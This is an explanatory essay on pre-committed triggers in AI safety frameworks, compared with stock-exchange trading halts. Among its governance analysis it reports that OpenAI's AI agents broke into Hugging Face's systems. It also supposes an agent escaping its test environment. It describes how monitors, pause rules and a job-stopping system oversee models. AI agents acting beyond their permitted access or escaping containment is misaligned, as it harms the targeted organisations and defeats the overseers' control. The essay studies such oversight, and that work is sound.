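# Automatic triggers in AI safety governance: when pre-committed responses help and when they backfire

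## What an automatic trigger is and where AI governance uses one

An automatic trigger is a rule that ties a response, chosen in advance, to a defined warning condition. In AI governance the condition is usually something that an AI model can do, and the response is usually a safeguard that the developer must have in place, with a delay if it does not. AI companies have published rules of this kind since 2023. Some laws now contain them, and so do proposals for treaties. People who favour them often compare them to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too far. ("Circuit breakers" is also the name of an unrelated training technique that makes a model break off harmful output.)

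Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes one such rule in detail. It addresses the fear that an AI model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that many more people could build one. In rough outline, the rule takes effect when a model can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such coaching. It may also store the model only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get hold of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run it and strip out its safeguards). A developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can. Karnofsky's notes describe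 the malicious person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and say that a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent.

### The parts of a trigger

Every trigger has a warning sign, which somebody measures or observes, and a threshold, the value at which a response is required. In Karnofsky's example, the threshold is that 10 percent chance. Nobody can measure it directly, because the experiment would require novices to make and release a weapon. Most AI policies therefore use the result of a capability evaluation as the warning sign. A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, and the developer uses it to judge whether the model has reached the threshold.

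*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists several substitutes for the impossible experiment. Researchers could give novices a laboratory task of similar difficulty that uses a harmless agent. They could also have a human expert play the part of the AI over a chat channel, find out which steps are hardest and where advice helps most, and build quicker tests from the transcripts. When Karnofsky wrote, most evaluations were simpler and consisted of questions about chemistry and biology. A model that fails easy questions is probably a long way from being able to coach a weapon-maker, but a model that passes them may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest practical tests, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passes one, no harder practical test remains,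 and he argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability.

Developers can also set the test threshold below the capability that worries them. Anthropic did this in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published framework for managing catastrophic risk. It planned to test a model each time the model's effective compute (computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and it aimed for a sixfold safety buffer so that a model would not reach that capability between tests.

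The response is what the rule requires once a model reaches the threshold, and it can range from a report to a halt. In the weapons example, the developer must put two safeguards in place and may not deploy or store the model until then. The release condition is what must be true for the response to end, which in this case is that the safeguards work. Meeting this condition depends entirely on the developer's own progress. A market can calm down during a trading halt, but a model's ability to coach a weapon-maker does not fade with time.

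An override is a power to stop or suspend the response in a particular case. Karnofsky's example has none, but he suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause. This is a written exception that lifts the commitment in stated circumstances, such as when a less careful competitor is close to building a more capable model.

Plenty of dangers do not need any of this machinery. If a safeguard is cheap and quick, Karnofsky points out, developers can simply adopt it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible. He reserves triggers for dangers whose safeguards are costly or take long to prepare, that might arrive fairly soon, and that could do enormous damage: a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a nontrivial likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. Fraud illustrates what this might leave out, since banks could respond to the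 first wave of AI-assisted fraud by improving their detection before losses became too large. His six candidates are

- advice to novices on chemical or biological weapons
- help for a state's programme to build such weapons
- much cheaper mass persuasion
- help for a state's cyber operations
- much faster discovery or exploitation of software vulnerabilities
- the automation of AI research itself.

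He calls the list a sketch, and the dollar figures are judgement calls rather than the product of a finished risk model.

### Where the idea came from and who uses it

In 2023, Karnofsky and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked on the idea and argued publicly for what they then called responsible scaling policies. (Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic and discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.) Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels used in American laboratories, with stricter requirements at each level. Anthropic also promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build larger models before it could meet the requirements for them, a promise it has since rewritten. In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of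 its Preparedness Framework, which graded risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework also set thresholds but, as Karnofsky notes, left the company to choose the safeguards for each one case by case. Much of the response to reaching a threshold was therefore not fixed in advance.

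In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI developers signed the same voluntary commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how it chose them, and to check whether its models had crossed them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could bring the risk below the thresholds. The companies would set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate".

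By then the general form was called an if-then commitment, a term Karnofsky credits to another paper. A developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if an AI model has a given capability, and to delay deployment or development if those safeguards are missing. The appeal is partly political, because someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who never expects them can both sign. The second person believes the promise will require little beyond testing.

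If-then commitments have spread quickly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and it describes if-then commitments as a key part of such frameworks. Several developers acted on their commitments that year. They announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they added safeguards as a precaution.

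It is much harder to say how well the commitments work. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies comply, and no standardised external audits. The frameworks also typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The count of 12 measures adoption, which is a weak guide to what a company will do when the response is expensive.

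### How automatic the triggers are

Most AI "triggers" prompt a human decision and do not stop anything by themselves. How automatic a rule is depends on what happens if a model reaches the threshold and nobody makes a decision.

A duty to report does not directly affect the model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, requires incident reports. A report gives someone else the chance to act, but the model keeps running if they do not.

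A duty to review requires someone to examine the evidence and reach a conclusion, but doesn't dictate what the conclusion must be. NVIDIA gives its models risk scores from 1 to 5. At 4, a business unit leader must approve after a detailed risk assessment, and at 5 the approval must come from an independent committee. Microsoft requires further review and safeguards at its two highest risk levels. A review has more force when it works as a gate that a model must pass before it can advance. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out a process in which a model needs a safety review before it can move from sealed-off research to use by employees, and again before public release, so the model stays at its current stage if nobody acts.

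The most drastically worded rules mostly belong here too. At the critical level, Meta's framework calls for an end to development, and OpenAI's calls for a halt until safeguards meet the standard for that level. But people inside the company decide, at their own discretion, whether a model has reached the critical level. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process.

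In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the critical threshold for cyberattack skills in the company's own safety framework, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It was also dealing with the aftermath of a July incident in which its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Some Astra jobs already met its new security requirements, but many others stayed paused until engineers had upgraded them. OpenAI presented the slowdown as time it wanted to take to meet its standards, which suggests a management decision rather than an automatic trigger. The company was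 also rewriting the framework now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The same OpenAI announcement contains a stricter kind of rule, a presumption in favor of pausing that staff must rebut. Detectors watch a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They must therefore pause if they are unsure, whereas a duty to review would let them decide what to do. People still carry out the pause, and their 30 minutes start only after the alert, which OpenAI aims to issue within 30 minutes. A real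 breach could therefore run for about an hour even if everyone kept to the timetable.

An automatic response with an override takes effect first, and people can lift it afterwards. The nearest AI example is the stopping system that OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced in November 2026, which cuts off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that a monitoring program can send the order without a person's decision, and the software then refuses every further request from that job. The system ends only one research job at a time, and OpenAI's staff can presumably start another.

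AI governance has no clear example of an automatic response without any override. Bengio and colleagues compare 12 company frameworks, and their summary shows none whose response takes effect without someone at the company carrying it out. Control Room refuses all requests if the system itself breaks down, but that protects against a faulty switch and is unrelated to how dangerous a model is. Stock exchanges use much more automatic responses than AI companies do, with trading halts that begin once prices have fallen by a set amount.

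Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits the leading companies with clear internal triggers and firm promises to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But he argues that firms resist codified triggers because these limit managers' discretion, which is valuable under competitive pressure. He proposes a registry, run by a public authority, where companies and government agencies would file their if-then plans in advance, including the reasoning that leads from a signal to an action. People would still decide whether to act, but a company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its declared trigger was met. No government has yet tested whether companies would file plans specific enough to hold them to.

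### False alarms and misses

A trigger can fail by firing when there is no danger (a false alarm) or by not firing when there is (a miss).

Capability evaluations can produce both misses and false alarms. Testers may underestimate a model, causing a miss, if they use poor prompts or do not give it the tools and extra training that a determined user would. A model may also do well because it has memorised similar problems from its training data, which causes a false alarm. A safety buffer makes misses rarer but increases false alarms, since some models will cross the lower threshold without ever becoming dangerous.

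False alarms, as Mengesha notes, weaken a rule's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while misses let harm build up unnoticed. The balance between the two also depends on how automatic the rule is. A person who reviews alarms before any response can filter out false ones, but can also rationalize ignoring a true one. OpenAI's 30-minute rule leaves less room for that mistake by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but it interrupts research whenever staff cannot settle the question in time.

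## Why decide in advance: when a fixed rule beats judgement on the day

A developer that gets a worrying test result could look at the evidence it has by then and do whatever seems best. At first it is hard to see how a fixed rule could improve on this, because a sensible decision-maker can always do what a good rule would require, and can do something else when the rule would be silly. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, a paper on the same question for central banks, says this objection was the weak point in the general case for rules until 1977.

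### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that making the best choice each day can produce a worse result than following a rule. The work contributed to their 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose society is better off if nobody builds houses there, but once houses exist, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. If people believed the government would never build the dams, they would stay away and no dams would be needed. But they know the government will want to protect the houses, so they build them, and the government builds the dams. The government made the best choice in the situation it faced, but the result is still worse than if a law had forbidden the houses. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors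 who expect that have less reason to invent.

Economists call this time inconsistency: the best plan made in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott demonstrate it with two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. On the day, the government treats the public's first decision as settled and chooses π₂ so that

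∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

The best plan made in advance has to satisfy a longer condition:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The added term is the effect of the later policy on earlier behaviour, which arises because people expect the policy. In the flood plain example, it is the effect of expected dams on the decision to build houses. The two conditions give the same answer only if this term is zero.

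This argument doesn't require anyone to be short-sighted, badly informed or at odds with anyone else. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the result was surprising for this reason, since it holds even in a society of identical households. The problem arises because a later government has no reason to count an effect that has already happened.

The AI equivalent of the houses is whatever a developer has built up by the time it gets the test result, such as an expensive trained model and customers who are waiting for it. Suppose the necessary safeguards take a year to build. If staff expect the company to release the model with or without the safeguards, they have less reason to start early. The company then has to choose between releasing an unprotected model and holding back an expensive one. A believable promise to delay the release gives staff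 more reason to start work on the safeguards a year ahead.

There is some evidence that a trigger can do much of its good before it fires. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several teams, including security and red teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its weaknesses), had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting the company's next level of safeguards in time. This is a company's account of its own policy, and a growing company might have hired many of these people anyway. Still, it suggests that a trigger might be worth having even if it never fires.

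Time inconsistency needs a different remedy from the more familiar worry that managers under commercial pressure will talk themselves into going ahead. An impartial decision-maker would remove that bias, but staff could still put off the safeguards, expecting that person to make the best of whatever situation staff had created.

### Making a promise believable

A promise to delay only changes what people do beforehand if they believe it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains how a person can gain by giving up freedom of choice. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to get it for $16,000. Saying he won't go higher achieves little if the seller knows he would. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth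 to him. If the seller knows about the bet, she can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

Schelling also describes how such a commitment can fail. If the seller doesn't know about the bet, it restricts the buyer without influencing her. The seller might also offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. And if the seller has meanwhile committed herself to accepting no less than $19,000, there is no sale, although both would have preferred one.

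The company frameworks on AI mostly rely on reputation, which Schelling considers a powerful way to commit and sometimes the only one. Reputation works only if outsiders know both what a company promised and what it did. A developer that publishes its thresholds but keeps its test results private shows them only the promise. A developer that can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic has done, can release itself from its commitment, like a buyer who makes Schelling's bet with himself. The bond Mengesha proposes, which a company would lose if it ignored its own declared trigger, is closer to Schelling's bet, provided that whoever holds the bond is unwilling to give it back.

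*How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) examines governments that promise to follow a rule for the value of their currency. A stronger commitment makes it more damaging to deviate from the rule, which the paper gives as a key reason why policymakers hold back from strong commitments. AI companies presumably make a similar calculation. They can sign a weak promise without much thought, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how much anyone has given up.

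### Speed, and people who disagree

Sometimes there is no time to decide on the day. An AI agent that has got out of its test environment can do damage in minutes, and a committee may need days to meet. Without a decision made in advance, there is often no decision at all. OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for rebutting an alert and its system for stopping a research job within 35 seconds both address such dangers.

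The argument from speed is much weaker for most capability thresholds, because a developer chooses its own release date and can usually study a test result for as long as it likes. Any hurry comes from competitors and customers. That pressure may be a good reason to distrust the developer's decision, but it doesn't mean people would be too slow to make it.

Deciding in advance may also be easier politically. Optimists and pessimists about AI risk can sign the same if-then commitment before either side knows which company or product it will burden. But they need a test whose result would persuade them both, and current tests may not be good enough for that.

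### What a rule gives up

A rule uses the information its writers had when they wrote it. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) analyses the choice between rules and standards as a choice about when to work out what a law requires. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles this before people act, while a standard, such as a ban on driving unreasonably fast, leaves it until afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards usually take more work to apply, because each person has to work out what they mean and a court then has to do it again.

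A rule is more worth the work of drafting if people will apply it often. With AI triggers, a developer may use the same test on every new model, but the most drastic response, a halt to development, might come up only once, in circumstances that nobody foresaw. Much of the work of drafting a rule for that halt would go into situations that never arise.

Kaplow's second point favours rules, because people are more likely to act on a requirement if they can find out what it is with little effort. An engineering team can plan for "no release until the model resists this attack for 40 hours" more easily than for "no release if the risk is unreasonable".

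He also distinguishes between fixing a command in advance and keeping it simple. A crude rule will catch harmless cases and let through harmful ones, but a rule fixed in advance can be detailed. For example, a developer could set different thresholds for a model it keeps on its own servers and one whose weights it publishes. The people writing the rule can therefore plan for some of what they will learn later by listing conditions now, but they cannot include a condition they haven't thought of.

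*Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) models the choice between a fixed rule and discretion for a government that manages its currency. The government is always tempted to devalue, because an unexpected devaluation raises employment. It also faces unpredictable shocks, and devaluing is sometimes a useful response. The best binding rule would have the government respond to the shocks without giving in to the constant temptation. If the only options are a permanently fixed exchange rate and complete discretion, either can be better, because the fixed rate avoids the constant inflation that the temptation causes but leaves the government unable to respond to shocks.

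An AI developer faces a similar choice. It always has commercial reasons to release a model, while new evidence about the model's dangers arrives unpredictably. A rigid rule looks better when the commercial temptation is strong and the evidence holds few surprises, and worse in a young field where researchers keep changing their minds about which dangers matter. AI combines strong temptation with many surprises, so this comparison doesn't settle whether a rigid rule is better.

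### Escape clauses

An escape clause is meant to keep the benefits of a rule while allowing for surprises. In a version Lohmann worked out in 1992, a government appoints a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does, but keeps the power to dismiss the banker if it accepts a penalty. Most of the time the penalty outweighs the benefit of dismissal, so the banker can keep inflation low. In an extreme shock, dismissal becomes a real threat and the banker gives way. The penalty has to be large enough to prevent routine use of the clause but small enough to permit its use in an emergency.

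For an institution that relies on reputation, the penalty for breaking a commitment depends on how other people react. In a later article, Lohmann calls this an audience cost, roughly the punishment a policymaker can expect from the public. Some breaches ruin an institution's credibility, while others matter too little for anyone to complain. A company that publishes an escape clause can't be sure how the public will react if it uses the clause.

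Obstfeld found that escape clauses can also go badly wrong. In his model, the government devalues when the benefit exceeds a fixed political cost. If workers expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages, which reduces employment and makes a devaluation more attractive. With the same political cost, the government might use the clause rarely and sensibly, or everyone might expect it to devalue, which can leave the economy much worse off than if the currency could never move. The damage occurs even in years without a devaluation, because wages have already gone up. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy, where unemployment in 1989 was 12.0 percent against a European Community average of 9.6 percent, although he suspected that public debt had also hurt the government's credibility.

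An AI company's escape clause could presumably fail in a similar way. If staff expect managers to use it, they will prepare fewer safeguards, which will give managers a stronger reason to use it. The problem Obstfeld describes arises when policymakers can invoke a clause whenever they are willing to accept a penalty. He contrasts such clauses with ones activated by a binding rule, which are better in theory but hard to enforce. A company could move closer to a binding rule by specifying exactly what must happen before its clause applies and letting someone else judge whether it has happened.

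### A small model

A simple calculation shows how the errors of a rule compare with the errors of a person. Suppose that an AI model is dangerous with probability p. If it is dangerous and nobody responds, the harm costs L. The response costs C whenever the developer uses it, whether or not the danger is real, and it averts the harm completely. The hit rate h is the chance of a response when the danger is real, and the false-alarm rate f is the chance of a response when it isn't. Then

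Expected loss = p(1−h)L + [ph + (1−p)f]C

The first part is the cost of misses. The second is the cost of all the responses, including the unnecessary ones.

Suppose p is 0.1 and L is 100. All the numbers here are illustrative, not estimates for a real AI system. The table compares a fixed rule with two people, one under commercial pressure and one impartial. The person under pressure rarely responds to a harmless model but misses 40 percent of the dangerous ones.

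| Who or what decides | Hit rate (h) | False-alarm rate (f) | Expected loss if C = 5 | Expected loss if C = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 8.5 |
| Decision-maker under commercial pressure | 0.6 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Impartial decision-maker | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| Nobody ever responds | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

When responding imposes little burden, the rule does better than the person under pressure because it misses fewer dangers and its false alarms do little harm. The two do equally well when C is about 12.9. At C = 25, the person does better, because the rule requires a burdensome response 26 percent of the time, against 10.5 percent for the person, and most of the rule's responses are unnecessary.

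The impartial decision-maker does better than the rule in both cases. On these numbers, a rule is only worth having if nobody impartial and competent is available to decide. Companies with a product to sell often have no such person. An outside body may be more likely to provide one, if it has the necessary access and expertise.

The result at C = 25 is less secure than it looks. The table gives the person under pressure the same hit rate at both values of C, but a response with a higher C is more tempting to avoid. If that person's hit rate at C = 25 fell below 0.35, the rule would be better again. A better test would have the same effect if it cut the rule's false-alarm rate from 0.2 to below about 0.12.

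### When a warning justifies a response

The model also gives a cut-off for responding. Let q be the probability that the danger is real, given the signal. Responding costs C, and not responding costs qL on average. It is therefore worth responding when qL is greater than C, or

q > C/L

With L at 100, the cut-off is 5 percent if the response costs 5, and 25 percent if it costs 25. Responding can therefore be worthwhile even when the danger is less likely than not. If the response costs 5, someone who bears all of that cost but only a tenth of the harm would wait until the probability reached 50 percent.

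When the rule in the table fires, the probability of danger is ph/[ph + (1−p)f], which is 0.08/0.26, or about 31 percent. When it doesn't fire, the probability is about 2.7 percent. A trigger based on this test is therefore useful only if the response costs between 2.7 and 31. If the response costs less, the developer should apply the safeguard to every model without waiting for a warning, as Karnofsky advises for low-cost safeguards. If it costs more, an alarm doesn't justify the response, and the developer needs a better test or a less costly response before committing to a trigger.

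The cut-off also shows when people who disagree about the danger can agree on a trigger. Suppose one person puts the initial probability at 10 percent and another at 1 percent. After an alarm from the rule's test, the first person's estimate rises to 31 percent and the second's to only 4 percent, so at C = 5 only the first would respond. With a test as accurate as the impartial decision-maker, their estimates would rise to 67 and 15 percent, and both would respond. At C = 25, the sceptic would still refuse. If nobody asks beforehand how convincing the test would be, an if-then commitment can hide this disagreement until the alarm comes.

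The effect of a fixed rule also depends on who can override it. Suppose a reviewer can call off the response, and the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the test's. An impartial reviewer would cut the loss at C = 25 from 8.5 to 4.8. A reviewer under commercial pressure would raise the loss at C = 5 from 3.3 to 5.5, which is worse than letting that person decide alone, because a warranted response now happens only if both the test and the reviewer get it right.

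The model leaves out how people react to a rule and how dangers change. People may prepare safeguards earlier, which is the benefit one would expect from Kydland and Prescott's argument, or they may find ways to stay below the threshold, so the model could understate or overstate the value of a rule. A test for one route to a weapon may also miss another that researchers discover later. The old rule's hit rate will then fall without anyone noticing, whereas a person using judgement can look for the new route. Choosing judgement now also leaves a developer free to adopt a rule later, once it knows more, while a developer that adopts an irrevocable rule now can't reconsider.

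### Taking the decision away from people

*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) proposes taking decisions about dangerous deployments entirely out of what it calls "compromised human discretionary loops". A team attacks a model before release and checks it against a list of critical hazard thresholds. A gate then gives each threshold a 1 if it is intact and a 0 if the model has breached it, and multiplies the results, so one breach makes the product zero however well the model does on everything else.

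A model that passes still needs an overall score of at least 80 and digital signatures from an oversight board and a risk officer. It then receives a token, and the servers will not run a model without one. The board can therefore stop a model that has passed but cannot approve one that has failed, so the block on a failed model would be automatic, with no override.

The best argument for deciding in advance is that people will eventually relax a limit if it is open to negotiation. Each exception can look reasonable when a release is due, and Amin and colleagues argue that a company that pauses voluntarily loses out in the market while its competitors continue. They also cite research in which human reviewers become tired, defer to the machine and approve whatever they see. If the response to a breach is already fixed, nobody has a reason to pressure the people who would otherwise decide.

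The proposal goes further than its evidence supports. Amin and colleagues base it on a review of 130 studies, but they report 4,286 search records in the text, while the figures in their table of searches add up to 589. They also concede that there is little proof that any of these measures reduces harm. Much of their case against human oversight concerns people who must check hundreds of outputs an hour, which is a poor guide to how well a board would decide if it could take weeks over a single release. If companies that pause voluntarily lose out to competitors, that is a reason to bind every company, but a law could do that and still leave the decision to pause to a person.

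Their gate also depends on human judgement, because people have to choose the thresholds and decide whether the attack team's results amount to a breach. The proposal moves much of that judgement earlier, when less money depends on the answer but people also know less about the model.

Karnofsky, who had helped to develop if-then commitments, set out the opposing case in February 2026. He had concluded that binding ones were harder to get right than he had thought. A commitment makes the wrong choice harder later on if its writers anticipate the future well, and otherwise it makes the right choice harder. The less confident they are that they can write a good commitment, the more reason they have to avoid a rigid one.

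He had seen this at Anthropic, where he had worked full-time on the company's policy since January 2025. One ambitious but achievable goal was to make models resist jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) on a few dangerous topics. He believes the company would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the policy. The policy also led Anthropic to put much more effort into stopping the theft of model weights, but he worries that this took attention away from less glamorous security work that would have protected the company against a wider range of threats. He also warns that people who find a requirement unreasonable will try to follow its wording rather than serve its purpose.

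Karnofsky's alternative is to publish ambitious goals that a company can realistically meet, and to rely on embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews if the company misses them. He is not neutral, since he led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy and was defending the result. But his examples are specific, and they count against the company's earlier approach, which he helped design.

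The disagreement depends largely on who is expected to use the discretion. Karnofsky pictures a company with many people who want to reduce risk, and he accepts that freedom to do the right thing is also freedom to do nothing. Amin and colleagues assume that commercial pressure will usually win. The size of the response also matters. A system that stops a single research job can tolerate many false alarms because staff can start another job. At the same false-alarm rate, a rule that halted all work on a company's best models would be very disruptive, and a person with no stake in the release could prevent a good deal of that disruption.

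## Trading halts: how they work and what they have done

Since 1988, a fixed rule has required American stock exchanges to halt trading when share prices fall far enough, even if everyone at the exchange thinks trading should continue. This market-wide rule halted trading on only five days between 1988 and the end of 2020. But exchanges record every trade, so researchers know much more about the effects of these halts than about those of AI triggers.

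### The American rules

*Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an investor page from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the rule for market-wide trading halts. The rule compares the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of 500 large companies, with its previous day's close.

- A fall of 7 percent (Level 1) before 3:25 p.m. halts all trading for 15 minutes.
- A fall of 13 percent (Level 2) before 3:25 p.m. halts it for another 15 minutes.
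- A fall of 20 percent (Level 3) at any time ends trading for the day.

Only Level 3 applies from 3:25 p.m. until the market closes at 4:00 p.m. According to the New York Stock Exchange's (NYSE) *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day, for at least 15 minutes. Trading in each stock resumes with an auction that sets a single price for the orders that have built up. On two of NYSE's exchanges, if the auction can't find a workable price within preset limits, the system widens the limits and tries again five minutes later.

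The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by exchanges and trading firms, describes how a market-wide halt starts without anyone's approval. A central data service receives a new value of the S&P 500 index every second. When the index crosses a threshold, the service sends a message and the exchanges stop trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds. The process is less automatic at CME, the Chicago exchange where investors trade futures on the index. Staff there wait to hear about the halt on a conference call and then stop futures trading manually. In March 2020 this took about a minute, during which investors traded about 4,400 contracts.

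A separate rule for single stocks, the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan, forbids trades outside a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, the band for a large company's stock above $3 extends 5 percent either way, so a stock averaging $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. For most smaller companies' stocks, the band extends 10 percent either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in the stock for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five. Because the band moves with the average, a stock that falls gradually can lose far more than 5 percent in a day without a pause.

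### How the thresholds reached their present levels

The rules were a response to the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* quotes the halts' purpose as giving investors more information and a better chance to assess it when prices were moving violently.

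A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady argued more bluntly that trading had broken down during the crash anyway, because the market had run out of buyers and systems had failed. The task force thought it much better to design halts in advance than to leave them to "chaos and system failure". Its argument assumes that trading will stop in a bad enough crash and that a planned stop does less damage than an unplanned one, so it applies even if nobody is tempted to break a promise.

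It did not tell the exchanges where to put the thresholds, and they have moved them several times.

| Rule introduced | First halt | Second halt | Third halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 points on the Dow (then 12%) | 400 points (then 19%) | None |
| January 1997 | 350 points (then about 5.4%) | 550 points (then about 8.5%) | None |
| April 1998 | 10% on the Dow | 20% | 30% |
| 2012 | 7% on the S&P 500 | 13% | 20% |

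The first thresholds were set in points, so they shrank as a percentage of the Dow as it rose. By early 1997, a 250-point fall would have been less than 4 percent. Rising prices had made the rule about three times as strict, though no one had decided to tighten it.

Even the new 350-point threshold was too low. The Dow reached it at 2:36 p.m. on 27 October 1997, after falling 4.54 percent. Trading resumed at 3:06, the index lost another 200 points, and at 3:30 it reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff later noted that the Dow had fallen as far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and found little sign that the market was running out of buyers. This was a false alarm, and it may have done harm. According to the MWCB Working Group, people in the industry believed that the low, closely spaced thresholds and the prospect of an early close might have added to the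 selling after the first halt.

The exchanges then raised the thresholds so far that the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 did not trigger a halt. The Dow fell about 9 percent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes, and some stocks briefly traded for a penny. The first threshold was 10 percent, and the first-level halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m. anyway. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market* (2019) recounts that the exchanges responded by introducing halts for single stocks, which the price bands later replaced. The exchanges also lowered the market-wide thresholds to today's levels. According to the Working Group, the industry had in effect compromised between a rule that halted trading too easily and one that didn't halt it when it should have.

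### Why the prospect of a halt changes trading

Halts can also affect the market before they start. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who know that a large enough fall will close the market. An earlier draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) explains the mechanism in detail.

The model has two groups of investors, who disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow. The more optimistic group borrows money to buy extra stock. Without a halt rule, the stock's price is an average of what the two groups think it is worth, weighted by their wealth. With the rule, the market closes as soon as the price falls to

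(1 − α)S₀

where S₀ is the price at the start and α is the largest fall allowed, such as 0.07. It then stays closed until the end of the trading period.

An optimistic investor who buys stock with borrowed money can limit losses by selling as the price falls. If the market closes, the investor can't sell and may be unable to repay the loan. Optimists therefore won't hold stock with borrowed money when the market closes. The price has to fall until pessimists are willing to buy what the optimists are selling. The pessimists alone therefore set the closing price, even if they hold little of the total wealth.

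In a hypothetical example, optimists think a share is worth $100 and pessimists think it is worth $90. If the optimists have 90 percent of the wealth, the price is about $99 in an open market and falls to $90 at closure. If the two groups are equally rich, the price falls only from about $95 to $90. This helps explain why the rule disturbs prices more when pessimists have a smaller share of the wealth, a result that surprised Chen and his coauthors.

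Optimists anticipate this, so they sell before the price reaches the threshold. Their selling lowers the price and makes it more volatile, which makes a halt more likely. This is called the magnet effect. In the model, the rule hardly changes the chance of reaching the threshold when the price is far away. The effect grows as the price approaches, but disappears very close to the threshold, because the price would almost certainly have reached it without the rule.

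This means that price records from before the rule existed will understate how often it will fire, and a regulator who relies on them is likely to set the limit too tight. In the model, a tight limit makes very large gaps between the day's highest and lowest prices less common, which could spare some investors from forced sales, but prices move more violently within that smaller range.

The closure in the draft lasts for the rest of the trading period, so it resembles the American 20 percent halt more than the 15-minute ones. A borrower who can sell again in 15 minutes has less to fear, so the magnet effect is presumably weaker for the shorter halts. The same effect can also occur without borrowing. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, shows that people who need to trade may hurry to do so before a halt, which can make prices less stable. Traders may also move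 from the main market to a smaller one, even if the halt will close both.

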